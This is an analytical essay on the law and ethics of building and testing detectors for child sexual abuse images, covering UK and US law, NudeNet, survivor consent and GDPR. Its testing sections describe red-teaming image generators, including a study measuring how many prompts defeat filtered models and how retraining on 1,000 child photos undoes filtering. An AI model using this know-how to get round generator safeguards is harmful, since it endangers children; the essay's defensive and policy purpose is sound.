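The bill would do little for anyone training a detector. It focuses on known images, which companies can find by hash matching, without a classifier. Its protection is meant for companies whose automated web crawlers pick up illegal images by accident, rather than for a team that deliberately assembles a training set. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) offers AI developers a classifier that looks for new abuse images in training data, prompts and outputs. Whether the bill would protect a company that found new images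 this way might depend on how broadly the institute wrote its practices.

The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which would let police and prosecutors store abuse images with commercial cloud companies, has advanced further. The U.S. Senate (2026) passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk, the last action listed by the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

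Under the Senate's text, a cloud company could not be sued or prosecuted over its storage work unless it was negligent, committed misconduct or acted for an unrelated purpose. It would have to encrypt the images, list the employees who had obtained access and normally keep the data in the United States. Its staff could access the images only with the agency's consent, and only for maintenance, technical assistance or running forensic tools.

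A company that trained its own commercial classifier on police evidence would fall outside those purposes. Running an existing classifier over a suspect's files at the agency's request would probably fall within them. It is less clear whether the company could build a new classifier from the agency's evidence at the agency's request. The bill's description of the company's services includes "technical and analytical assistance", which might cover this. But the provision on access mentions only technical assistance, so a cautious company would want Congress to clarify the wording first.

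The Senate's text would require an independent auditor to check the company's security, encryption and control of staff access every year, but not whether staff used the images only for the permitted purposes. A company could therefore pass every audit while training on evidence it was only supposed to store.

### The British defence and the police database

In England and Wales, a developer can at least argue that its purpose was lawful under the crime-prevention defence in section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978. The defence covers crime anywhere in the world, so it could apply to a classifier built to detect abuse on foreign websites.

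The classifier's purpose is to detect crime, so most of the argument would be about necessity. A developer could point to the Polish experiment as evidence that a classifier needs real images. Prosecutors could reply that the developer should have bought an existing classifier, or sent its software to a body that already held the images. The second reply is particularly strong because the defence requires that it was necessary for the defendant personally to make the image. A company that wanted its own classifier only to save on licence fees would probably fail this test, while one that needed to detect something existing tools missed would have a better case.

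The developer would also have to justify the size of the collection. A small set for measuring recall would be easier to defend than a large one for training.

The largest British collection is the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which the Home Office launched in 2014. Police forces and the National Crime Agency add images they seize, and officers use the database to recognise known files and identify victims. No statute gives developers a right to use it. A company has to work with the Home Office or the police, and would ordinarily need written authorisation of the kind the Crown Prosecution Service's memorandum describes.

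Some companies have gained this access. In 2019 the Home Office announced new tools for the database, including an algorithm that sorts images by severity. The British company Vigil AI has marketed the CAID Classifier, which it developed with the Home Office. Developers with this access face much less legal risk than those who rely on section 1B alone, but the government decides who gets it. A university team that wanted to challenge the accuracy of an official tool would need permission from the authorities that use it.

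### Who can supply the tools Ofcom requires?

More companies will soon need such a classifier. On 16 November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules that require large platforms to look for abuse images even when nobody has seen or fingerprinted them before. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that this duty covers only content users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom warned that high costs alone would not excuse a platform from complying.

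A platform can license a classifier instead of training one itself. The finished software contains numbers learned from the training images rather than the images themselves, so using it does not ordinarily count as possessing those images. That might change if someone could extract recognisable images from the model.

Thorn is an obvious supplier. A company that has worked on CAID with official permission could be another, if its agreement allowed it to sell the result to platforms. The Internet Watch Foundation may train its own classifiers under the prosecutors' memorandum, so it could also offer one. Large American platforms could use classifiers they had trained in the United States, but they would then depend on the uncertain argument about reported images.

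A platform that trained its own classifier in Britain would still need the section 1B defence. Ofcom's rules would help it show that it was trying to detect crime, but they would be weaker evidence of necessity, because a platform can meet a duty to use a tool without building one. The same issue would arise if the platform retrained the classifier on images it had caught, since retraining would involve new copies. Buying a finished tool is much safer legally, so the rules may strengthen the few organisations that already have access to abuse images.

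Ofcom told platforms that it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting abuse images, and dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud. But platforms will find it hard to check a supplier's claims about recall. Unless they get permission to hold illegal images, they will have to trust the supplier or ask an authorised body to test the tool.

The rules do not require platforms to choose an officially accredited tool. Under a separate power, Ofcom can order a company to use particular accredited software, even on private messages. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools. Ofcom could also help platforms that buy a classifier voluntarily by publishing the results of any accreditation tests on restricted images.

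### Exemptions in other countries

Canada's exemption is unusually open to research. Under the Criminal Code, a court cannot convict someone whose act had a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art and posed no undue risk of harm to people under 18. A developer could plausibly rely on either science or the administration of justice. The burden is also lighter than in England, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R v Katigbak* (2011) that the accused only has to raise a reasonable doubt, although the court will look for an objective connection between the act and the purpose. Prosecutors can use the harm requirement to challenge careless storage even when the research is genuine.

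Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code protects conduct that is of public benefit and goes no further than that benefit requires. Conduct qualifies only if it helps to enforce the law, investigate breaches or administer justice, or if it is scientific, medical or educational research that a minister has approved in writing. The person's motives are irrelevant. An independent laboratory would probably need the minister's approval, while one that worked for the police might not.

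The Australian Code also has a defence for people who develop or update content-filtering technology in good faith. This is closer to an exemption for safety filters than anything in the American statutes. But the work must follow arrangements recognised under Australia's online-content laws, so a company that collects images is not protected merely because it calls its product a filter.

In Germany, section 184b of the Criminal Code exempts possession of these images solely to carry out state tasks, tasks under an agreement with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. The exemption also covers giving the images to someone else for such a purpose, so a police force could supply them to a contractor. A developer with a public contract has a strong case for exemption. It is less clear that a private company could create a "professional duty" by telling its own engineers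 to build a classifier, because any employer could then exempt itself.

EU law largely leaves this question to national governments. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires them to punish intentional possession and distribution of such images "without right". According to its preamble, that phrase allows defences for medical, scientific or similar purposes. The European Commission's 2024 proposal to recast the directive keeps the phrase. A defence available in one member state does not automatically apply in another. A German contractor could hold a collection lawfully and still expose a partner elsewhere in the EU to prosecution by sending it there.

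## May developers risk producing abuse images to test a model?

The Canadian, Australian and German exemptions mostly matter to people who handle abuse images that already exist. Someone testing an image generator risks making a new one. If a prompt gets past the model's safeguards, the software generates an indecent image of a child on the company's server, and the tester has made that image. Even if the model refuses, the tester could still be liable, because British and American law both punish attempts, although a tester who expected a refusal could deny intending to make anything.

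*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes creating such images as illegal "in all contexts". This slightly overstates the law, because a British tester could plead the section 1B crime-prevention defence at trial. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* more carefully describes companies as either blocked from testing or facing "significant legal risk". Most companies have avoided direct tests and used indirect methods, which AISI considers imperfect.

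The government based its case for changing the law partly on figures from the Internet Watch Foundation. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page that may hold many images. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

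### The British testing defence

Parliament addressed the problem in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to people authorised to carry out "technology testing activities", but it does not protect testers by itself. That section and section 112, which lists the offences the defence can cover, came into force on 29 June 2026. As of early December, ministers do not appear to have made the regulations or named any testers, so a developer who generates an abuse image in a test still has to rely on section 1B.

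The Act defines technology testing by its purpose. A tester may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would cover taking apart a tool seized from an offender. A tester may also check whether a technology can be used to create such material, whatever its makers intended. This second purpose covers ordinary commercial models. It is probably the more important one, because the Act's new offence of making or possessing an image generator applies only to tools made or adapted for abuse images. In March 2026 Lord Clement-Jones complained in the House of Lords that the bill did not address general-purpose models that users can manipulate into producing abuse images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images, some of them involving children.

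The defence can cover making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children. It can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. It can cover possessing a "paedophile manual" too, so testers could check whether a chatbot writes advice on grooming children. Hanson gave such testing as an example of what the government wanted to add to its original, narrower clause.

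The list also includes the new image-generator offence. Offenders often retrain a freely available model on pictures they choose, and a tester who wants to know how easy that is has to try it. That would mean adapting a tool to create abuse images, which the new offence forbids. Ofcom's staff and helpers have their own defence to this offence, but it doesn't cover the images. If they ran a seized generator to see what it could do, they would need a second defence for whatever it produced.

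The list omits two other offences in the same Act, which cover pornography that portrays sex between relatives and pornography that portrays sexual activity with someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. A test could accidentally produce either kind of image. The omission probably matters little, because people who can prove a legitimate reason for possessing the image have a defence to both offences, and neither offence was in force when the Act became law. Ministers can also add offences to the list by regulation. The UK Government justified this power partly by the risk that Parliament would change the law on prohibited images and forget to update the list.

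### Who decides, and on what terms

Both Houses of Parliament must vote to approve the regulations, but they do not vote on the individual testers. Ministers choose the testers and may set conditions for each one outside the regulations, a task the UK Government calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The argument for this is speed, since testers and technology both change, and a delay could leave a new kind of generator untested. The drawback is that Parliament could approve the scheme without knowing which companies would use it or how they would have to store the material they made.

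The government has named AI developers, child-protection charities and its own departments as possible testers. AISI expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations". It is working with the Home Office and outside experts on conditions to stop images leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees to cover the scheme's running costs.

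Regulations may also make it an offence to breach a condition, punishable only by a fine. Making an indecent image of a child can carry ten years in prison, so it matters a great deal whether a tester who breaches a condition also loses the defence. Section 111 leaves this to the regulations, along with whether testers must prove that they stayed within their authorisation. If any breach removed the defence, an engineer who kept a file a day too long could in theory face the original charge, but if no breach did, a careless company would risk only a fine. The regulations could avoid both results by removing the defence only for serious breaches, though they would then have to define "serious" precisely enough for a tester to follow.

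One scheme will cover the whole United Kingdom. Ministers in London have to consult the Scottish government but do not need its consent, even though the Scottish Parliament could have legislated for its own testing defence. The British government's reason, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), was that separate powers could lead to different criteria and safeguards and leave testers unsure of the law. The Scottish committee that examined the bill observed that governments can also achieve consistency by coordinating separate laws. A single authorisation is simpler for a company with staff in London and Edinburgh.

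### Can testers keep the images to train a detector?

Authorised testers will hold illegal images paired with the prompts that produced them, and the images could be labelled as they are made. This collection would be very useful to a developer building a detector for AI-generated abuse images.

The government's first version of the power expressly allowed "the retention of information" in connection with tests. Section 111 omits that phrase, but its wording is broad enough to make it unnecessary, since it covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. Keeping an image long enough to document a failure, or to compare it with a repaired model's output, is easily connected with testing. The government also presented the new clause as an expansion of the old one, which suggests that Parliament did not drop the phrase to stop testers from keeping what they make.

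Training a detector is much harder to fit within the two permitted purposes. Both are about finding out what a technology can create, whereas a detector finds images that already exist. A company could argue that building an output filter is the natural next step after a failed test, citing Hanson's statement to the Lords that the defence would help companies "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). But Hanson was describing what companies could do with the knowledge they gained, and they can act on that knowledge without training on the images. Ministers could not easily permit such training through regulations either, because regulations cannot authorise more than the Act allows.

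The defence probably permits a developer to evaluate a filter on newly generated images. Commercial image generators usually come with filters that check prompts or finished pictures, and a tester who wants to know whether the product can be used to create abuse images has to run those filters too. The test would therefore show how often the output filter missed an illegal picture. A developer who wanted to train on the images would still have to rely on section 1B.

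Even with permission, the images might not make a good training set for a general detector. They would all come from a few models, so a classifier could learn the visual quirks of those models instead of anything about abuse.

### The American position

A British authorisation gives no protection abroad. If a tester in London sends prompts to a model running on a server in Virginia, the model may generate the image in the United States, where Congress has not enacted a comparable defence.

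American law is less strict about wholly virtual images, but testers cannot rely on this because they cannot know before running a prompt whether the model will draw an identifiable child, or whether a jury would find the picture obscene. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2025 that legal risk was hindering this kind of testing. Pfefferkorn has argued for a federal safe harbour for testers, or for an assurance from the Justice Department that it will not prosecute them.

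The assurance would be quicker than a statute, since it needs no vote in Congress. Like the British prosecutors' memorandum, it would leave the offence in place. A later administration could withdraw it, and state prosecutors would not have to follow it. A statute would last longer and could bar lawsuits, but Congress would have to define good-faith testing in advance, without having vetted the companies that would rely on the definition.

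Arkansas criminal law has an exemption for testing. It removes the risk of state prosecution there, but a state cannot excuse anyone from a federal crime. Federal law covers images made or sent using computers and networks that cross state lines, and practically every commercial AI system uses these. An Arkansas company could therefore follow the state's rules and still face federal charges. The exemption would also not protect the company if it sent the images to colleagues in a state without a similar one.

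OpenAI proposed its own safe harbour in April 2026. The company has an interest in one because it would be among those protected, but people also try to misuse its model, and it has few lawful ways to find out how they might succeed.

A newer US Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act*, would increase the need for testing. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff drafted it for chatbots that children can use. A provider would have to assess risks to children before release, before any update with materially different features, and every year after release. It could not knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that depicts child sexual abuse material or helps users create sexualised depictions of a child. A company would struggle to show that it had been careful without finding out what its model can generate. But a duty to assess a risk does not by itself authorise anyone to make an illegal image, so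 testers would still need express protection, in that bill or another.

### Testing with a stand-in

Developers can partly test a model without producing anything illegal. They can disconnect the image generator, send forbidden prompts to the filter that screens users' requests, and count how many get through. This tests the filter adequately but doesn't show what the model would have drawn. They can also check separately whether the model draws children and whether it draws adult nudity. A model that does both may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no abuse images.

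Because models can combine concepts in this way, child-safety organisations including Thorn recommend removing pictures of children from training data that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow such recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, a study from December 2025, describes a way to test whether the removal works. The researchers replaced the illegal combination with a harmless one, a child wearing glasses. They tried to remove every picture of a child from the training data, left in other pictures showing glasses, and then tried to make the model generate a child wearing glasses.

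The researchers first measured how completely a developer can remove images of children from training data. They compared more than 20 automatic methods that analysed the images, the captions or both. The best method found 94% of the images of children. If a large training set contained 100 million such images, that method would miss six million.

The researchers then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. They retrained only the part that turns a prompt into a picture, and reused existing parts to process the prompt and compress the image. Human raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

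To compare the models, the study counts the prompts an attacker needs. If each prompt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Difficulty is measured as the smallest number of prompts, *n*, that gives a chosen chance of at least one success. With the filtered models, an attacker needed at most 12 prompts to get an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability. If "high" means 95%, each prompt succeeded about 22% of the time. Even if a filter cut that rate to 1%, an attacker would need only about 300 prompts to reach the same 95% chance, which would take 25 minutes at five seconds an image.

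Filtering did make the children in the models' pictures look at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, which would matter to an offender looking for young children. But most of the effect of filtering disappeared when the researchers trained the filtered models further on 1,000 pictures of children. The models then needed roughly as many prompts as the unfiltered ones, and the age difference shrank to two years. The researchers also showed that such retraining can restore a model's ability to depict children even after perfect filtering. Because anyone who can download a model can retrain it, the researchers conclude that current filtering gives no protection to downloadable models and limited protection to models a company keeps on its own servers.

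The filtered models also became worse at lawful tasks, such as drawing playgrounds and generating images of young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or "mother".

The stand-in is good evidence that removing children from the data does not remove a model's ability to draw them in new combinations, but weaker evidence of how many prompts an offender would need. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while a sexual scene changes the pose, the body and often the number of people, so the illegal combination might be harder for the model to produce. Commercial products also have filters that look for sexual content and would not react to glasses. The figure of 12 prompts applies to the model alone and could be far from the number needed to defeat a complete product. Measuring that number directly would require the tests that the British defence is meant to allow.

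### Objections to the defence

Baroness Kidron, a British peer, objected that the new power was "permission, not obligation". A company that would rather not know what its model can produce may decline to apply. It may even have a legal reason to decline, since a record of failed tests could help someone who later sues it. According to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but also wanted testing to be mandatory.

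Kidron proposed an amendment, published by the UK Parliament, that would have required online services, including large language models, to assess whether people could use them to create abuse images. Companies covered by the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days. Kidron told the Lords that companies would also have had 14 days to reduce any risk. Another peer said such a duty would help parents who sued a provider for damages, as Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records.

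Hanson had argued at an earlier stage that this would burden Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and duplicate the Online Safety Act. By March 2026 the government was offering an amendment to bring more AI services under that Act, and Hanson asked Kidron to withdraw her own amendment. Kidron replied that officials had described a policy covering only chatbots, which would leave out other generative models. The final section on image generators contains no duty to assess.

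Lord Davies, for the opposition, raised a more practical concern about the amendment, that companies would be assessing their own work. Davies asked what standard they would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. The same concern applies to voluntary testing, because a company could run a few easy prompts, find nothing, and advertise that it had tested its model under government authorisation. If 100 prompts produce no illegal image, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such prompts would succeed, and a determined offender will try more than 100. Ministers could address this by making authorisation conditional on running a minimum test or publishing the method.

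Companies might also use the defence to excuse conduct unrelated to safety. The British scheme is fairly well protected against this, because a tester needs permission beforehand and the defence covers only testing, not what a company's users generate after release. An American safe harbour open to anyone who met general conditions would be easier to abuse, since someone caught with generated images could claim to have been testing. Requiring testers to register before they start and to log every prompt would make it harder to claim this falsely.

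Testing also exposes staff to the images. If a model failed as often as the filtered ones in the glasses study, a tester who ran 100 prompts would produce about 22 illegal pictures. Software could do most of the scoring, but someone would have to check part of it. Developers could limit the harm by stopping a test at the first confirmed failure, which is often all they need to know before repairing the model. Stopping there would not let them compare two safeguards, which requires a failure rate for each.

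AISI accepts that testing base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people download and run themselves. The 1,000 pictures used to undo the filtering in the glasses study were ordinary pictures of children, which an offender can collect legally. Authorised testers could at least measure how much retraining it takes to defeat a safeguard while the company can still decide to keep the model on its own servers instead of publishing it.

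## What do these datasets mean for the people pictured in them?

Most of the abuse images used to train detectors show real children, none of whom agreed to be photographed. Developers can rarely ask for their consent afterwards, because police never identify many of the victims, some are still children, and some have grown up without knowing the pictures exist.

Survivors who are able to answer want different things. *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ballin, Humphries and colleagues, 2025) quotes a woman known as Amy, whose uncle abused her, as saying of the pictures, "I want it all erased." It also quotes a lawyer for abused children, several of whose clients would have welcomed police use of their images to track down abusers. The lawyer thought consulting victims would return some of the control the abuse had taken from them.

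### What survivors have said

Hardly anyone has asked survivors what they think of using these images to train detectors. Ballin and colleagues searched academic databases and the publications of agencies and charities, and found no substantial research on survivors' views of how organisations use the images. The best source they found was a Canadian charity's 2017 survey of 150 survivors, who came disproportionately from northern and western Europe. That survey and related studies found that survivors remain anxious because they do not know who has seen the pictures. A training collection is another place where someone might see them.

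Kelly Humphries, a survivor and former police officer who co-authored the review, also worked on a study that asked survivors this question. According to Monash University's *Handle with care* (2025), the researchers interviewed 13 survivors and 11 professionals in policing, justice or policy, and collected 87 anonymous survey responses. They found widespread mistrust of current practice. In a collective statement, participants wrote that for many of them even lawful use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm".

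The study shows that some survivors object, but not how many. Its participants volunteered, and not all of them appear in abuse images. The statement also combines police work with research, though someone who objects to a university's classifier might accept a police search for an abuser. The laboratory that led the study has an interest in the result, because it also runs a project that builds detectors from donated photographs.

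The study's 24 recommendations include a scheme in which survivors could choose to hear how institutions use their images, and victim impact statements that would remain on record, but not a ban. Humphries said some survivors want to be informed and others do not.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the charity behind the 2017 survey, recommends that platforms use AI classifiers and human moderators to catch abuse images that the authorities have not seen before. A survivor could support this and still not want pictures of their own abuse used to train the classifiers.

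### NudeNet

Developers who want to avoid abuse images often train on adult pornography, but NudeNet, a popular collection, contained both. It has more than 700,000 images collected from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, offered it for download from June 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected were abusive, about one in every thousand.

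More than 120 of the images showed victims the charity could identify or already knew of, including Canadian and American survivors. Some showed sexual acts. The charity matched the dataset against known material and checked the results by hand, but did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the full number may be higher. But its total of 680 includes suspected and "other harmful" material, so some of those images may not be illegal.

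The abuse images were probably collected along with the rest of the data. Lloyd Richardson, the charity's director of technology, blamed indiscriminate collection and called the problem "largely preventable".

More than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used its images or used a classifier trained on them. The charity reviewed 50 of these projects and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. If those 50 were typical, about 65 projects used the images. Teams that used only the classifier did not need to hold the pictures, but their work still depended on the pictures.

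Academic Torrents took the images down after the charity sent a removal notice. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded or classifiers they had already trained. Maiberg (2025), in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, says that having the images on a computer is technically a crime, even for people who did not know they were there. That overstates US law, under which prosecutors must prove knowledge.

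The charity began its search after a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Russo was building an app that detects nudity on the user's device and wanted to test it on the NudeNet dataset. He unpacked the dataset into his Google Drive. On 31 July 2025 he lost access to his Google account, including 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps and their advertising.

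Russo appealed the same day and explained where the images came from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and to the Canadian charity. Google restored the account only after 404 Media contacted the company, which then said its review should have found that the upload was "non-malicious".

Russo discovered the problem because Google had suspended him, although the article's headline says Google banned him for finding the images. Google's scanning worked as intended, but its appeals process failed. Russo had named a public dataset that the company could have checked.

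Russo had no practical way to check the dataset himself. NCMEC shares its hashes with platforms, and a lone developer has no obvious right to them. Checking 700,000 pictures by eye would have meant viewing the abuse. Once he knew what the dataset contained, he also had too many images to use the American defence to possession. Other users may have had suspicions and kept quiet, but Russo is the only one known to have reported the dataset to an organisation that then investigated it.

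His case supports giving developers a lawful way to have a dataset screened. It does not show that they should be free to train on abuse images, since he wanted adult pictures. An authorised body could have checked NudeNet against its hash list in 2019 and caught any images already on the list. Instead, people building safety tools to protect children copied the dataset's pictures of abused children for six years.

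### Photographs that people chose to give

My Pictures Matter tries to build a collection with consent from the start by asking adults to donate photographs of themselves as children. The project belongs to the AiLECS Lab, a partnership between Monash University and the Australian Federal Police. Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* announced it in 2022, with a target of at least 100,000 images by the end of that year.

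Other collections of children's photographs were assembled with weaker consent or none. *The perpetual twilight of records* (Rolan and Lewis, 2024) lists two that universities in Spain and Ireland harvested from the web without consent. A third, for facial recognition research, came from Australia's passport database. Parents had agreed to secondary use of the photographs, but only because they could not apply for a passport otherwise.

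Donors to My Pictures Matter must be at least 18. They use a website that explains the research and asks for their consent to that specific purpose. They then upload their photographs and give their age in each one, the place and the decade. The only contact detail the website collects is an email address, which the laboratory stores separately. The donors' consent does not cover facial recognition. A police employee working in the laboratory may use the pictures for its research, but the police may not put them into their own systems.

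Donors can withdraw a single photograph or everything they gave. One donor had wrongly believed that another person in a picture had agreed to its use. The laboratory deleted that picture and kept the rest of the donation.

Withdrawal gets harder once research begins. Researchers are meant to work from fixed editions of the dataset so that others can repeat their experiments, and Rolan and Lewis acknowledge that removing a picture from those editions is complicated. Deleting a picture also would not change any model already trained on it. If a donor's email address stops working, the laboratory cannot ask them about new uses. It also has to trust donors who say that other people in a picture agreed, because checking would mean collecting more personal information.

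Several survivors asked whether they could donate ordinary photographs from the years when they were being abused. The project welcomes these as long as they show no nudity or illegal activity. Donating gives people whose images were taken and used without their consent a rare chance to decide whether their images are used.

The photographs can teach a model to recognise children in everyday settings, and they include full-length pictures, which a collection of faces would lack. The donor's own record of age is probably more accurate than a stranger's guess. But the pictures are old. An 18-year-old donor's photograph from age two is about 16 years old, so pictures of the youngest children will have the clothes, rooms and image quality of an earlier period.

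The donations also leave out the hardest cases for detectors, which are innocent nudity and sexualised poses. The laboratory plans to train a detector on the donations and on adult pornography made and collected with consent, but the pornography would not fill either gap. Rolan and Lewis think police will very probably still need real abuse images to test and certify the detector.

### Intimate images and their fingerprints

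Adults whose former partners threaten to post intimate pictures of them face a related choice about whether to share the pictures with a platform so that it can recognise and block them. In November 2017, Facebook began a pilot with Australia's eSafety Commissioner. A person reported the threat to the Commissioner and sent the picture to themselves on Messenger. A trained employee then looked at the picture and computed a hash, which Facebook used to block later uploads. Facebook kept the hash and said it would delete the picture.

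Many people found it perverse that someone afraid of exposure had to send Facebook a nude photograph. But if an employee hadn't checked the submissions, anyone could have had a news photograph or a rival's advertisement blocked.

Later services hash the picture on the person's own phone or computer. StopNCII, which a British charity launched with Facebook's parent company in 2021, sends only the hash to participating platforms. NCMEC's Take It Down does the same for pictures taken before the person turned 18. Nobody has to see the picture at submission, so platforms have to guard against false submissions by checking the pictures that match the hash.

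The Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline run Report Remove for children in the UK. Analysts assess each picture before hashing it, so a child has to let a stranger see it, but platforms receive a hash of an image that someone has confirmed is illegal. The foundation's *Sexually Coerced Extortion* describes the service and says about nine children a week use it to report extortion. In 2025 the service received 1,894 submissions and took action on 1,175, according to the foundation.

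On-device hashing, such as StopNCII's, lets victims block a picture without handing it over. But each hash identifies only one picture and contains far too little detail to teach a classifier what other abusive pictures look like. Anyone who wanted to volunteer an image for training would have to send the image itself, as in Facebook's pilot. Even a survivor's consent would not make it legal for a developer to hold pictures of child abuse.

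### Can use without consent be justified?

The main argument for using abuse images without consent is that it protects other children. A child in a newly made picture may still be living with the abuser, and cannot wait for developers to trace thousands of unknown adults who were pictured as children and ask for their consent. How far this argument justifies using the images depends on how much real images help, and the evidence that they help is stronger for testing filters than for training them.

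Developers may need a large collection, but they rarely need any particular person's pictures. If one survivor objects, leaving out their images would hardly affect a classifier trained on thousands. Protecting children may therefore justify using images of people who can't be asked for consent, but it is a weak reason to override a known refusal. However, if many victims from one group refused, the detector could become worse at finding similar children.

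The evidence is too thin for developers to presume that most victims would agree. The lawyer's clients wanted police to catch abusers, which is a more direct use than training software, and the Monash participants expressed mistrust.

Training a filter on these pictures still involves people, who have to label them and study the software's errors. This weakens the more modest defence that training adds no new viewer because software does not look at pictures as people do. That defence is partly true when the software runs on a server where the police already keep the images. Survivors' anxiety also comes partly from not knowing where the images are, so a promise that only a machine will process them does not fully address it.

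Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped create PhotoDNA, told Maiberg that the victims in NudeNet had "almost certainly not consented", and that noble ends did not justify the means there. His objection clearly applies to NudeNet, because its distributors gave the pictures to anyone who wanted them. Applied to all datasets, it would also rule out PhotoDNA's hash lists, since someone has to hold an abuse image, normally without the victim's consent, to compute its hash.

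Hash matching helps the person in a picture by stopping that picture from spreading, while training a classifier on it mostly helps other people. That makes training harder to justify, but it does not make consent essential. Police study pictures of one child to find an abuser who may be hurting another, and few people would want them to get permission first.

Rolan and Lewis argue that technology meant to prevent exploitation should not depend on exploitative uses of data, and that people's silence does not count as consent. They are right about silence, but it does not count as refusal either, and a child nobody has identified can neither consent nor refuse. Under a strict consent rule, developers could not measure how many real abuse images a detector misses. Rolan and Lewis do not call for such a rule, and ask developers to avoid exploitative practices "wherever possible".

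Contacting the people pictured can itself harm them. Ballin and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which Ost and Gillespie concluded that telling adults about abuse images of themselves that they may not know exist would probably do more harm than good. That analysis was theoretical and involved no survivors, but it is a reason not to contact everyone in a collection.

A register that survivors could choose to join would avoid this problem. The United States already lets victims opt in to hear when their images were evidence in a conviction, so that they can claim compensation. A similar register could record survivors' refusals to have their images used for training. A body that already holds a survivor's images could compute their hashes and remove any matches from training sets, without anyone looking at the images again. Unidentified victims could not join, so whoever holds their images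 would still decide for them.

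## When does privacy law allow safety training without consent?

Consent is one of six grounds on which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation use personal data. A company that wants to train a safety filter on its users' words can usually look to another, but its options narrow quickly when the words are private or reveal something sensitive.

Suppose a company that runs a social app wants to train a classifier to flag harassment, using 100,000 of its users' messages. Recipients reported half of them, and the company will pick the other half at random so that the classifier also learns from ordinary conversation. The GDPR applies to all the messages, whether they come from public chat rooms or private chats. The private ones also fall under an EU law on the confidentiality of communications, which is harder to satisfy.

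### Legitimate interests

The company would most likely rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal ground. It would have to show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that users' interests and rights do not override its own.

Protecting users from harassment easily counts as a legitimate interest. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that companies can develop AI models on this ground, and gave improving cybersecurity as an example of a legitimate interest.

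The company would find it harder to show that it needs the messages. If it could build an equally good classifier from published collections of abusive comments, or from messages donated by volunteers, it would fail this part of the test. It could reply that private harassment often depends on what has passed between two people. "See you tonight" can be a threat, and a classifier trained on public insults would not learn to recognise it. The company's argument would be stronger if it measured how much worse such a classifier performs on private messages than one trained on them. It would also have to explain why it needs 100,000 messages and say whether it could remove the names.

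The last part of the test weighs the company's interest against the users', including what users could reasonably expect. Using reported messages is easier to justify than using randomly sampled ones, because someone who reports a message expects the company to read it. Training also exposes messages to the people who label them and to anyone who later steals the collection. The company's case is stronger if it stores messages briefly and restricts access to them, and weaker if the users include children.

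Users can object to any use based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It would struggle to show that it needs one person's messages out of 100,000. It would have a better argument if most of the harassers objected, because the classifier would then have little harassment left to learn from.

### Using old data for a new purpose

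People sent these messages to talk to each other, so training a classifier on them is a new purpose. The GDPR allows a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, a company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it has.

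In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database to deal with a technical fault. Digi kept the copy for almost 18 months, and a hacker accessed it during that time. The Court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with serving those customers, but that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required.

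The social app can argue that a harassment filter is similar, because it helps keep the service usable for the people who wrote the messages. The storage limit would be more of a problem, because developers like to keep training data so they can retrain a classifier when people invent new insults. A company that kept every message for that reason would be in much the same position as Digi.

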